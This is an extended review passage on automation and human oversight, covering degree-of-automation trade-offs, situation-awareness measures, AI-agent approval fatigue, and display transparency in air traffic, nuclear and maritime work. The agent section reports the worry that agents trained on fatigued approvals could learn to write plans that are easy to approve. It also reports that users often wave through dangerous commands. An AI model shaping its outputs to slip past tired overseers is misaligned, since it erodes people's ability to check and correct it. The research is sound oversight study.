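If automation helps on ordinary days and hurts on bad ones, designers need to know how both effects grow as more is automated. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They divided the work into four steps, from acquiring information to carrying out an action, and counted a system as more automated if it did more of one step or also took over a later one. Because the experiments measured very different things, the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings. It runs from −1 to +1, where +1 means that the measure rose with every increase in automation.

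| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance and somewhat less work for operators, but also with less situation awareness and worse recovery when the automation failed. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for "degree of automation"), call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. Although awareness fell on average, the results varied across the eleven experiments. It fell in five, did not change in four and rose in two.

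Six of the experiments compared an aid that only analysed information with one that also recommended or selected an action. In these, the trade-off was much steeper, with a tau of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues suggested that people who choose their own actions have to think the situation through, which prepares them to take over. They advised keeping operators involved in selecting and carrying out actions wherever a takeover would be critical.

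The figure of −0.90 deserves some caution because only two of the six experiments, both from Manzey's laboratory, measured performance after a breakdown. One of them, the life-support study, compared an aid that diagnosed the fault, one that also listed the necessary actions, and one that carried them out once the student had confirmed. Students had trouble returning to manual work only after using the third aid. In that experiment, the difficulty appeared one step later than the boundary Onnasch and colleagues drew.

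Sarter and Schroeder's experiment with professional pilots, which Manzey and colleagues summarise, gives better support for the boundary. An aid warned the pilots of ice on the wings or the tail, and one version also recommended what to do. When the aid was wrong, both versions made the pilots' decisions worse, but the version with recommendations did more harm. Pilots followed its recommendations even when the feel of the aircraft contradicted them.

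### The nuclear control room

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubt that the trade-off holds for professionals doing complicated work. They point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and that those four offer little support for it. One of them, by Metzger and Parasuraman, tested air traffic controllers and contributed a tau of zero on every measure. However, the meta-analysis recorded a zero whenever a difference was not statistically significant, and a real difference can miss significance when an experiment has too few participants.

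Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, reanalysed four studies from nuclear power plant simulators. In one, from 2009, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power while operators stepped in when systems failed. The researchers identified 17 probable out-of-the-loop episodes and had an expert examine each. They concluded that the expected performance losses were absent. Another of the four studies is weaker evidence because most of its participants were engineers, who worked alone and did not have to use the automated procedures.

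*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports the main experiment. Licensed operating crews worked through realistic procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. Situation awareness rose with automation, but the researchers found no effect on workload or on how well crews handled failures.

Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment did not test their claim. A valve in the plant failed, but the computer support kept working. An aid that helps crews manage faults might well improve their response to a fault if the aid itself does not fail. A rough equivalent in air traffic control is a pilot who turns the wrong way while the aid works normally, whereas the lumberjack effect concerns an aid that misses the conflict. But Skraaning and Jamieson fairly object that laboratory studies rely heavily on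 sudden, unexplained breakdowns that real operators seldom meet.

How the experiment measured awareness may explain more of the difference. Crews rated how important various plant readings were, but an operator taking over needs to know whether a valve is open, not just that it matters. The crews also reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty with more automation, which suggests the trade-off was present. With only eight crews, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect on performance.

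The setting could also matter. Licensed operators have years of training and work in crews, so one person can notice what another has missed. The procedures also gave them little reason to turn to other work. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for complex workplaces. The trade-off is reasonably well established for novices whose aid breaks down during a simple task, but it is uncertain how much of it remains for experts working in teams. The controller with the two airliners resembles the nuclear operators more than the students.

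### AI agents and approval fatigue

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that plans and carries out a task in many steps. A coding agent, for example, reads files, edits them, runs commands and reacts to the results. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents are harder to oversee than systems that produce a single prediction or risk score. The person has to follow plans, tool choices, commands and intermediate results that arrive faster than anyone can review them, while also trying to get their own work done. Many agents stop to ask for permission, and after enough requests users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues call this approval fatigue.

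Their article is a position paper that reviews other people's research and reports no new experiments. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement about the company's coding agent, reports that users approve 97 percent of the agent's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate alone doesn't show whether users are checking them. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

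Anthropic has an interest in these numbers because it used them to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check. The testers had none of their own files at stake, but this does not easily explain the decline over a session, since the stakes were just as low at the start. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, although the people who reach a fiftieth prompt may also be the ones who click fastest.

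Mitchell and colleagues disagree with the view that the effects are exaggerated and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while the plan is still unfolding. They agree that better explanations and logs would partly solve the problem, but note that explanations can increase unjustified trust and that no interface cures the fatigue of a long session. They also say nobody has shown that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They add that training could make things worse if developers treat a tired person's approvals as a sign of good work, because an agent might learn to write plans that are easy to approve.

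The argument that operators adapt is hardest to dismiss on lasting mental decline, because the evidence for such decline is recent. It is less convincing on fatigue within a session, because operators who click without reading are also adapting to requests that are mostly harmless.

### What a required click leaves out

Requiring approval stops the process from going ahead without the operator, but it does not make the operator work through the problem. In the life-support experiment, the most automated aid acted only after the student had confirmed its diagnosis and plan. Students who used this aid were therefore in the loop, but they were the ones who struggled when it broke down.

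An earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, which Manzey and colleagues also describe, gave a contrary result. One group's aid acted by itself unless they vetoed it, while another group had to carry out the recommended actions themselves. The group with the veto took over better after a breakdown, apparently because they had spent more time checking the diagnoses. The groups also differed in time pressure, and practice affected the results, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of who carried out the actions. Still, it suggests that an operator who supervises the aid (on the loop) can sometimes understand more than one who carries out its recommendations (in the loop).

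Adding approvals may even reduce awareness. If each routine prompt uses up some attention, a controller who confirms every track and predicted conflict will have less left for the heading. The type of question also seems to matter. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans its agent proposes, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Some of that gap must come from taste, since users can reject a sound plan because they wanted something else. But a plan also gives people something to think about, which is a reason for the air traffic aid to ask the controller which of the two airliners should turn rather than ask for approval of a heading.

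## How much of the machine's picture must the operator share, and how is that measured?

The controller needs some of the aid's stored information to decide which of the two airliners should turn, but it isn't obvious how much. Some designers want operator and machine to have the same picture. Others want the pictures to match only on what both of their tasks require, and a third group thinks compatible pictures are enough. The choice affects what the controller's screen has to show and what a test of shared awareness should count as success.

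### The same picture, a common part, or pictures that fit together

The goal of an identical picture for operator and machine appears mainly in project plans and military writing. AISA, a European research project that ended in 2022, aimed for air traffic controllers and an AI system to share "the same team situational awareness". According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, this would enable the system to reach the same conclusions as the controllers and explain its reasoning. CANSO's *Skyguide evaluating Artificial Intelligence to automate ATCO monitoring tasks* reports that Skyguide, a Swiss air traffic company that took part, regards such sharing as a prerequisite for advanced automation. Taken literally, this goal would require the operator to know everything the machine has stored.

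Humr, Canan and Demir (2024), in *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems*, cite a military definition under which a group shares awareness if it "understands a given situation in the same way". They argue that autonomous systems cannot share awareness with people in this sense because such systems cannot reason about what would have happened had things been different, have too few possible responses to match the variety of real situations, and lack anything like the signals of pain and pleasure by which a person recognizes that something matters. The argument is conceptual, and much of it depends on how demanding the definition is.

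Endsley and Jones ask for less, since their 2001 definition limits shared awareness to what both team members need. In an example from the National Academies committee, an air operations officer and an army officer both follow the weather. The air operations officer works out how it will affect flight patterns, and the army officer works out how it will affect troop positions and supply vehicles, but neither has to draw all of the other's conclusions.

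Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and colleagues treat awareness as a property of the whole system of people and equipment. They draw on the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, who studied navigation on navy ships and found that the thinking was spread over several people and their instruments. In Stanton's version, a task activates certain pieces of knowledge, each of which may be in a person's head, on a display or in a database. People with different jobs will understand even the same fact differently, so Stanton and Salmon do not expect them to have identical pictures. They want each person to know what their own job requires, and information to pass between people when someone needs it.

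Emergency medicine shows the appeal of sharing only part of the picture. A dispatcher, a paramedic and a hospital team all work on the same patient with different information, and none of them could do their job with everyone else's data on the screen. But in *From 911 to Hospital*, a study based on interviews with 25 emergency clinicians, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) warn that team members can perceive the same cues, understand them differently, and not discover this until their actions clash.

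### More aircraft pairs than anyone can hold in mind

A machine that tracks more than a person can remember is a hard test for all three views. An aid has to compare every pair of aircraft to find every conflict, and n aircraft form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a sector with 32 aircraft has 496. Software can recalculate the closest approach of each pair within seconds, but a controller could not read 496 distances before they went out of date.

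Requiring the operator and machine to share a literally identical picture therefore fails, and AISA's designers did not attempt it. Their software discards pairs of aircraft that are of no interest to the controller, such as two that will pass 25 nautical miles apart, since a conflict usually means coming within five. A weaker requirement is that both team members have access to the same data, which Samardžić, Radišić and colleagues (2022) describe as necessary for team awareness in *Novel Artificial Situational Awareness System is Comparable with Human Situational Awareness*. That is reasonable, but a controller may have access to 496 distances without being aware of any of them.

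Endsley and Jones's definition works better, because only a few pairs matter to both controller and aid at any moment. But someone has to decide which pairs those are, and the answer changes with the work. If conflict detection breaks down, the controller needs to know about every aircraft the aid was handling, so an overlap that is large enough for ordinary work can be too small for a takeover. The National Academies committee considers how much to share an open research question. It expects the answer to depend on the task, on how much faster the machine works than the person, and on whether the division of work is fixed or flexible.

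The volume of information causes the least trouble under the distributed view, since nobody has to hold all of it, but coordination is harder. Samardžić and colleagues report that Stanton's group expects distributed awareness to increase workload and uncertainty, because there are more pieces of knowledge to manage and track. The view also makes it easy to count information as known when nobody is acting on it, as in the near-collision between the DC-10 and the L-1011. A defender of the distributed view would answer that the first controller's knowledge never reached the one who took over, so their two pictures were incompatible. That is true, but finding such a mismatch before a near-collision requires someone to write down who needs to know what, and the result would look much like Endsley and Jones's list of shared requirements.

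In practice, the two camps differ mostly in what they study. Endsley examines what each person knows, while Stanton and Salmon examine how knowledge moves around the system. Both approaches are useful, but an account of oversight needs Endsley's, because the controller has to recognise a bad heading and reject it.

### The traffic, the aid and the division of work

The controller and the aid have to agree on more than the converging airliners. Endsley's framework in *Supporting Human-AI Teams* (2023) divides the content of shared awareness into taskwork, agent and teamwork awareness.

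Taskwork awareness concerns the job itself. In the radar room it covers the aircraft, the weather, and how far apart the two airliners will be in five minutes.

Agent awareness concerns the team members, including the machine. The controller needs to know whether the aid is working properly, how good its data are, how certain its prediction is and what it will do next. Samardžić and colleagues summarise work on air traffic control by Åsa Svensson, who uses the term "boundary awareness" for knowing which current conditions, such as a storm, could affect the automation's performance.

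Teamwork awareness is knowing who is doing what. A controller and an aid may both have a correct picture of a conflict, but if the controller assumes that the aid will send a heading and the aid is set to wait for the controller, nobody turns either airliner. This team would still get a perfect score on a test that covered only the traffic. The risk is greatest where person and machine reassign tasks as they go, as in EASA's Level 2B. In older systems with a fixed division of work, operators could learn their responsibilities once, in training. The National Academies committee points out that when responsibilities shift during the work, people have to track them just as they track the traffic.

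### What the machine needs to know about the operator

An aid might also use data on the operator's workload, fatigue, attention or plans. The committee says that AI systems may need such a model of their human teammates, but it lists the benefit as an open research question. It also asks whether a system should adapt to the individual, to the role or to any human user, and how people would follow the resulting changes in its behaviour. If an aid took over more conflicts whenever the controller seemed tired, without notifying the controller, the controller could lose track of which conflicts it was handling.

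Choosing how to respond to a drop in awareness is difficult even with good data. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (Smith, Endsley and Clark, 2025; Tristan Endsley, not Mica) suggests that a system could hand tasks back to an operator whose awareness is slipping, to re-engage them. If awareness fell critically low, the paper suggests, the system might instead have to take over the tasks in which the operator is likely to make mistakes. An aid that misjudged how far awareness had fallen could therefore hand tasks back when it should take them over, or the reverse.

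The operator's intentions may matter more than their state. A controller who does nothing about two converging airliners may have overlooked them, or may be planning to turn one of them in two minutes. The radar data are the same in both cases. An aid with a record of the controller's plans could warn in the first case and stay silent in the second. A later European project, AWARE, scheduled to run from June 2024 to November 2026, aimed to build an assistant that anticipates controllers' needs by working out their intent and goals. JKU Linz's *AWARE* describes a present imbalance in which people are trained extensively in what their machines can do, but the machines have no comparable information about people.

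### AISA compares a machine's picture with controllers' awareness

AISA is a rare case in which researchers built a machine's representation of a whole traffic situation and scored it alongside human awareness. Its knowledge graph, a database of objects and the relations between them, holds facts about the aircraft, routes and airspace. Machine-learning modules predict where aircraft will go and which pairs will conflict. A reasoning engine then applies rules that the team derived from controllers' expertise.

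One of the system's tasks is to check whether an aircraft will reach the altitude at which it must leave the sector. The system calculates how far the aircraft still has to climb and how long it will take to reach the exit point. An aircraft with 4,000 feet to climb in five minutes must average 800 feet per minute, so if it is climbing at 600, the system reports that it will not reach the altitude in time. The team automated 46 of the 57 monitoring tasks it had defined. According to CORDIS, the system takes about five seconds to process one traffic situation, which is close to the time between refreshes of a controller's display.

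For the comparison, 20 licensed controllers worked simulated traffic at Skyguide. After two introductory runs, each completed four scenarios with up to 32 aircraft. The researchers planted problems in the scenarios, such as an aircraft that flew past its assigned altitude or did not follow a speed instruction. They then picked 20 of the 80 main runs at random, ran the system on the recorded traffic, and counted lapses by the controllers and by the system on five indicators.

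| Indicator | Cases | Controllers' lapses | System's lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing that an aircraft departs from its instructions | 458 | 18 | 0 |
| Handing aircraft to the next sector on time | 307 | 4 | 0 |
| Registering aircraft that have called in | 533 | 4 | 0 |
| Keeping aircraft out of restricted airspace | 120 | 1 | 0 |
| Detecting conflicts | 78 | 16 | 10 |

The system missed nothing on four indicators. On conflicts, it had lapses in 13 percent of cases, compared with 21 percent for the controllers. Samardžić and colleagues attribute the system's ten lapses to its machine-learning module rather than its rules. CORDIS lists that module's accuracy as 70 percent, lower than you would expect from the comparison.

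The results favour the machine partly because the researchers held it to a different standard. A controller had a lapse if they did not correct a deviation within 30 seconds, or if an automatic conflict alert went off, so a controller who saw the deviation but dealt with something more urgent first would count as unaware. The system only had to produce the right message. The controllers were also talking to pilots and doing a second controller's job on an unfamiliar simulator without some of their usual warning tools, while the system only monitored. The scoring counted missed problems but not false alarms, so a system that constantly announced every possible problem would have scored perfectly.

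Samardžić and colleagues conclude that the system could identify and complement all the lapses in human awareness. For conflicts, the totals do not establish this, because a single score for each side doesn't show whether any of the system's ten lapses involved the same aircraft as the controllers' sixteen. The two together would have caught everything only if none did. Wherever both missed the same aircraft, the system would have been no help.

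Controllers had mixed feelings about working with the system. They generally disliked getting information through recorded voice messages because they expect only pilots to talk to them, and some thought the messages came too early. Tomislav Radišić, the project's coordinator, says in CORDIS's *AI assistant helps air traffic controllers maintain situational awareness* that there were "no lapses in situational awareness", but the table lists ten. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership that funded AISA, more cautiously calls the machine's awareness comparable to that of humans but says a lot of work remains to integrate the two.

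### Asking, timing, rating and sensing

In its comparison, AISA inferred what controllers knew from what they did, so it could not distinguish a lapse of awareness from a late or deliberate decision. Other methods try to measure awareness more directly.

The best-known measure of situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Mica Endsley developed. The experimenter freezes a simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict, blanks the screens and asks questions. An air traffic controller might have to say what altitude an aircraft is at, whether it is following its instructions, and which two aircraft will come too close if nobody acts. The experimenter then checks the answers against the simulator's records, which gives separate scores for perception, comprehension and projection. However, researchers cannot freeze real air traffic, and they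 have to know in advance which questions matter.

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the simulation running and the displays visible. The operator signals that they are ready, hears a question and answers it, and the experimenter records how long this takes. An operator who has the answer in mind responds at once, one who knows where to look takes a little longer, and one who has lost track has to search. SPAM therefore counts knowing where to find information on the screen as part of awareness, which suits the distributed view. However, operators can put off a question until they are less busy, and so avoid being tested when their awareness is most likely to be poor.

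With the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), operators rate after the task how much attention the situation demanded, how much they had to give, and how well they understood what was going on. The usual score is understanding − (demand − supply), so a controller whose understanding stays the same can get a lower score because the shift was busier. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) used SART with 18 people who watched simulated ground vehicles and drones. Scores were lower for drones because demand was higher and understanding was lower, and only the drop in understanding is clearly a loss of awareness. The paper also cites a comparison in which SAGAT reflected how accurate people's knowledge was, while SART was more closely related to how confident they felt.

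A more basic problem with self-rating is that people cannot report what they have failed to notice. In AISA, controllers judged their own awareness more critically when they were aware of the machine's. Self-ratings cannot show whether they had discovered gaps in their knowledge or just lost some confidence.

Unlike these three methods, sensors would not require the operator to answer questions, which makes them attractive for an aid that has to adapt during real work. Smith and colleagues had 31 people operate a simplified set of aircraft tasks while wearing six kinds of sensor, which recorded brain activity, eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and sweat. The simulation froze twelve times, and each time participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a fuel pump was on, whether a tank's level was rising, and whether the tank would drop below its limit within 30 seconds. The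 researchers then tried to predict participants' scores on these questions from the sensor data.

They measured success with Q², which compares a model's errors on new data with the errors from always guessing the average score. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the model does no better than the average. Q² was 0.36 for overall awareness, 0.26 for projection, 0.14 for perception and 0.00 for comprehension. So the sensors provide some information, but far too little for an aid to determine whether a controller has understood a conflict. Comprehension is also the level that suffered under automation in Endsley and Kiris's driving experiment, so it is the level an overseer's aid would most need to measure.

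### How good are the measures?

Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, examined 243 studies that used SAGAT, SPAM or their variants. SAGAT was more sensitive. It detected a difference in awareness that researchers had expected, for instance between two displays, in 94 percent of studies, compared with 64 percent for SPAM. The two predicted performance equally well. Endsley found no sign that SAGAT mainly tests memory or disrupts the operator's work, whereas SPAM interfered with that work in 40 percent of the studies that checked.

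Endsley has a stake in SAGAT's success, but others also favour it. In *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), Moens and colleagues reviewed 14 earlier reviews covering 38 measurement tools and recommended SAGAT as current best practice, although they noted concerns about its ease of use. They also explain that the 94 percent figure covers only studies that applied SAGAT as intended, and that the figure across all 152 relevant studies was about 86 percent. In an earlier review, *Situation awareness measurement*, however, Salmon and colleagues concluded that no valid and reliable technique yet existed for military command and control, where many people work in different places.

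The most damaging objection concerns the link between awareness and performance. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, show that Endsley counted a study as fully supporting the link if even one of its correlations was statistically significant, and then averaged only the significant or nearly significant correlations. Endsley's reason was that not every kind of awareness is relevant to every kind of performance. That is fair, but researchers have to decide what is relevant before looking at the results, because otherwise the data can hardly count against the theory.

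Bakdash and colleagues calculated how easily a study passes such a test. If the true correlation is 0.29 and a study has 24 participants, a single test has a 41 percent chance of reaching significance. With three independent tests, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − (1 − 0.41)³, or about 79 percent. Most of the studies reported several correlations.

They then reanalysed 38 of the papers using all 241 reported correlations, and the average correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.29. Squaring these figures shows that the share of variation in performance associated with awareness fell from about 21 percent to about 8 percent. Even 0.29 may be too high, because 14 of the papers between them mentioned 139 further results without giving details, often because the results were not significant. A newer meta-analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026),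 also found a moderate positive association.

A display that raises SAGAT scores may therefore do little for safety, so an authority that approves an aid should measure performance as well. SAGAT may still be a good test of what a person knows. Bakdash and colleagues suspect similar problems in Endsley's sensitivity figures, which used the same at-least-one rule, but did not reanalyse them.

### Scoring agreement and accuracy: an invented example

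SAGAT can also measure shared awareness if experimenters ask both team members the same questions. When one member is a machine, the experimenters look up its answers in its stored data. In an invented example, the simulation with the two airliners freezes and the experimenters score the controller and the aid on ten yes-or-no questions.

| Result | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 6 | Both have the airliners on converging paths |
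| Both wrong in the same way | 1 | Both rely on a faulty altitude reading |
| Only the aid right | 2 | The controller has missed a speed change by a distant aircraft |
| Only the controller right | 1 | The aid's data lack a descent agreed by radio |

The controller and the aid agree on seven of the ten questions, but both are correct on only six. Measuring agreement alone would count the faulty altitude as a success. Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues (2021) therefore measured the accuracy of a team's awareness in *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat*. They found that accuracy had a curved relationship with performance, so one more correct answer may not correspond to the same change in performance at every score.

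Agreement on seven out of ten questions is also only slightly more than chance would produce. The controller is right on seven questions and the aid on eight. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right 56 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.8) and both wrong 6 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.2). Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, so they would agree on about six questions out of ten without sharing a picture of the situation.

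The score also depends on which view of shared awareness the experimenters hold. If they think the controller should have the same picture as the aid, the score is six out of ten. Under Endsley and Jones's definition, they would first remove any question that only the controller or only the aid needs to answer. If the controller doesn't need the two facts about distant aircraft, the score becomes six out of eight. On the distributed view, the score is nine out of ten because nine facts are correct somewhere in the system, but the aid can use the descent communicated by radio only if the controller enters it.

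The three disagreements are useful because a display that showed them would give the controller a reason to check. To catch the faulty altitude, the controller would need a source independent of that reading, such as a second altimeter on the aircraft.

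## How can a decision aid let the operator follow each step?

A proposed heading alone gives the controller little to check. The controller has to see what information the aid used and what it concluded to notice that it has missed a descent agreed by radio or relied on a faulty altitude. Designers use the term transparency for showing the operator, during the work, what the machine is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. Showing more doesn't always help, because everything added to the screen takes time to read and some of it annoys people.

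### Three levels of transparency

Several experiments on transparency use a model that Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) proposed in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory. They identified what an operator needs to know about the machine at each of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness: perception, comprehension and projection. At Level 1, the display shows the machine's current state, its goals and the action it proposes. Level 2 gives the reasoning behind the proposal, including any constraints. Level 3 gives the proposal's predicted outcome, its chance of success and the uncertainty of the prediction.

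For the two airliners, the controller's screen might read as follows (the figures are invented).

| Level | What it covers | On the controller's screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | State, goal and proposed action | Conflict between two airliners. Goal: at least 5 nautical miles apart. Proposal: turn the northern one 20 degrees right |
| 2 | Reasoning | On present courses they pass 3 miles apart in six minutes. A left turn would conflict with a third aircraft. Assumes both airliners stay level |
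| 3 | Predicted outcome and uncertainty | After the turn they pass 7 miles apart, or between 5.5 and 8.5 depending on the wind |

A controller who had just agreed a descent with one of the pilots would catch the aid's error at Level 2, where the screen shows the assumption that both airliners will hold their altitude. Level 1 shows only the turn, which looks plausible. Level 3 could mislead the controller because the predicted seven miles depend on the same wrong assumption. The range of 5.5 to 8.5 miles accounts for uncertainty about the wind, which the designers thought to calculate, but not about the altitude.

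Endsley's levels of awareness build on one another, but Chen and colleagues do not think an operator always needs all three levels of transparency. They suggest that when time is short, the proposed action and its projected outcome may be enough. The radar screen would then omit the line about level flight. Bhaskara (2017) reviewed the early experiments for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* and noted that nobody had tested this suggestion.

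Chen and colleagues want operators to trust a machine only as much as its reliability warrants, which may mean trusting it less. If an aid is unreliable, a transparent display should make that obvious. A good experiment therefore has to include some bad advice and measure how often people reject it, as well as how often they accept good advice.

The model's designers also expected more information to mean more work for the operator. To limit this, they suggested having software do the projections and replacing some of the text with graphics, such as sizing a vehicle's icon to show how soon it will reach its target. An air traffic display could draw the predicted gap between the airliners as a band, with a wider band for a less certain prediction.

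### Catching a wrong plan

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* ("UxV" means any kind of unmanned vehicle). Participants sent unmanned vehicles on missions with the help of a software agent, which recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Everyone completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight missions, the recommended plan was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. Participants were in much the same position as a controller who has heard something on the radio that the aid has not received.

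The simplest display showed only the plans. The next added the agent's reasons in a text box and a wheel-shaped graphic whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and coverage. The fullest display also showed what the agent was unsure of, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. Bhaskara reports the following results, except that the first row is calculated from the reported increases.

| Display | Accepted the plan when it was right | Rejected the plan when it was wrong |
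|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% |
| Plans and reasoning | 87% | 67% |
| Plans, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Five of every eight recommendations were good and three were bad, so at these rates participants decided correctly about 5.5 times out of eight with the simplest display and 6.9 times with the fullest. Seeing the reasoning helped them accept good plans and reject bad ones. Seeing the uncertainty information made little difference when plans were good but helped people reject bad ones, which matters more for oversight. Even with the fullest display, participants followed about one in five bad plans. Mercado and colleagues found that the fuller displays did not increase workload or response time.

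The experiment's conditions favored transparency more than real work would, because the information behind the agent's reasoning was always accurate. An aid with a faulty altitude reading would display that reading as part of its reasoning. The experiment also measured participants' decisions rather than their awareness, so it doesn't establish that they understood the situation better.

Only one of the five studies that Bhaskara reviewed measured awareness. In that study, by Selkowitz and colleagues, participants monitored a simulated robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers, and answered questions whenever the simulation paused. Their comprehension and projection were best when the display showed predicted outcomes as well as reasoning. When it also showed uncertainty, their scores no longer differed significantly from scores with simpler displays.

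Extra detail can also do harm. In a study by Wright and colleagues, participants guided a convoy while an agent recommended route changes. They followed fewer wrong recommendations when the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area. The improvement disappeared when the display also gave the time of the fog report. An hour-old report is ambiguous because the fog may have cleared, and participants got no help interpreting the report's age. A controller might have the same trouble with a display that gave the age of a flight plan but not whether the pilot was still following it.

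Other experiments found drawbacks that Mercado and colleagues did not. In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) gave participants a similar task, defending a base with a team of unmanned vehicles. More transparency improved their performance and made their trust more accurate without significantly increasing perceived workload, but they took longer to respond. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) evaluated an interface of the same type. Operators performed better when the interface showed uncertainty but seemed to find it less usable. The National Academies committee also cites a study in which uncertainty information increased workload, although most of the studies it cites found no increase.

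### Transparency on a ship's bridge

Ships' navigators face a slower version of the controller's problem, with vessels on converging courses and rules about who gives way. *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024) tested 34 navigators on displays from a system that steers a ship clear of other vessels and shallow water by itself. The navigators had to interpret what the system was doing in 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. The displays had four levels of transparency, each showing a different combination of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

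Greater transparency improved situation awareness without increasing mental workload. Complex traffic generally worsened results, but it did not reduce comprehension when navigators could see the system's reasoning. This is encouraging because comprehension suffered most under automation in Endsley and Kiris's driving experiment. However, navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display included its reasoning, so Van de Merwe and colleagues advise care in applying the method to time-critical work.

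The experiment tested how well navigators understood a manoeuvre, which is only part of being able to stop a bad one. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the dissertation that includes the experiment, reports that the researchers designed the display by first observing and interviewing 11 navigators to find out what information they use to avoid collisions, then refining the design in workshops with five. A maker who only displays the software's internal variables can't expect the same benefit.

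The placement of information also affects how well operators can follow it. In *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), five people supervised an autonomous vessel with a warning system that described hazards in words. The upper of two screens showed the warning and the text, and the lower one showed a map with the ship's predicted path. Participants who concentrated on the camera view often missed details on the map, such as the marked position of the hazard, and those who relied on the map paid less attention to the moving scene. All five still took over safely when they had to, and all preferred the system to no guidance. Five participants are enough to reveal such a problem but too few to show how common it is.

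### Transparency during the work, explanation afterwards

The National Academies committee distinguishes a transparent display, which shows the operator what the system is doing in real time, from an explanation, which gives the logic behind a past recommendation or action. The same fact can serve both purposes. "Assumes both airliners stay level" makes the aid transparent if the controller reads it while deciding on the turn, and it serves as an explanation if a supervisor brings it up after the shift to show why the aid proposed a bad heading.

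The committee expects operators under time pressure to decide mainly from the display. Explanations help them later, by improving their general understanding of how the system works. For example, a controller who learned after one shift that the aid doesn't receive radio instructions would know on the next shift to distrust its predictions just after agreeing a descent with a pilot. When operators have time to study a recommendation before acting on it, an explanation can improve the decision itself.

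Some researchers doubt that operators under pressure can use even the display. The committee cites Miller, who argues that people in demanding military work have no attention to spare for evaluating an AI system, and should learn about it in training and briefings beforehand or in reviews afterwards. Others reply that if a system keeps learning, what its operators learned in training will go out of date, so they need live information. This reply will apply less to aviation if EASA's proposed ban on learning in service takes effect. Even then, a controller would need a live display to see that the aid is currently using the wrong altitude.

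According to studies the committee cites, even explanations with no meaningful new information can lead people to rely too heavily on a system. An explanation that leads an operator to accept a bad heading leaves them worse off than no explanation would.

### Showing the inputs instead of explaining the output

A decision aid can instead show operators the information the machine used and let them form their own view of the situation. Divya Srivastava and Karen Feigh, engineers at the Georgia Institute of Technology, call this contextual information. They argue that a typical recommender observes and interprets the situation for the person, who is brought in only to make the decision. Adding an explanation doesn't change this, because the person still has to work backwards from the recommendation to the situation.

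Srivastava and Feigh (2024), in *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*, compared the two methods using data from 180 people recruited online. Each participant played a spacecraft commander who had to approve or abort a probe's landing on Mars. Participants studied six charts of the planned descent, including its speed and heating, and made a provisional decision. The aid then displayed its recommendation, and they made a final decision. The experimenters had scripted the aid to be right 60 percent of the time and to fail in particular weather conditions, so participants could learn when to distrust it.

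One group had only the charts and the verdict. A second group first saw three screens of context, covering navigation data, the weather and the probe's expected entry angle. For a third group, each verdict came with a one-sentence explanation citing two or three of the charts. A fourth group got both the context and the explanations.

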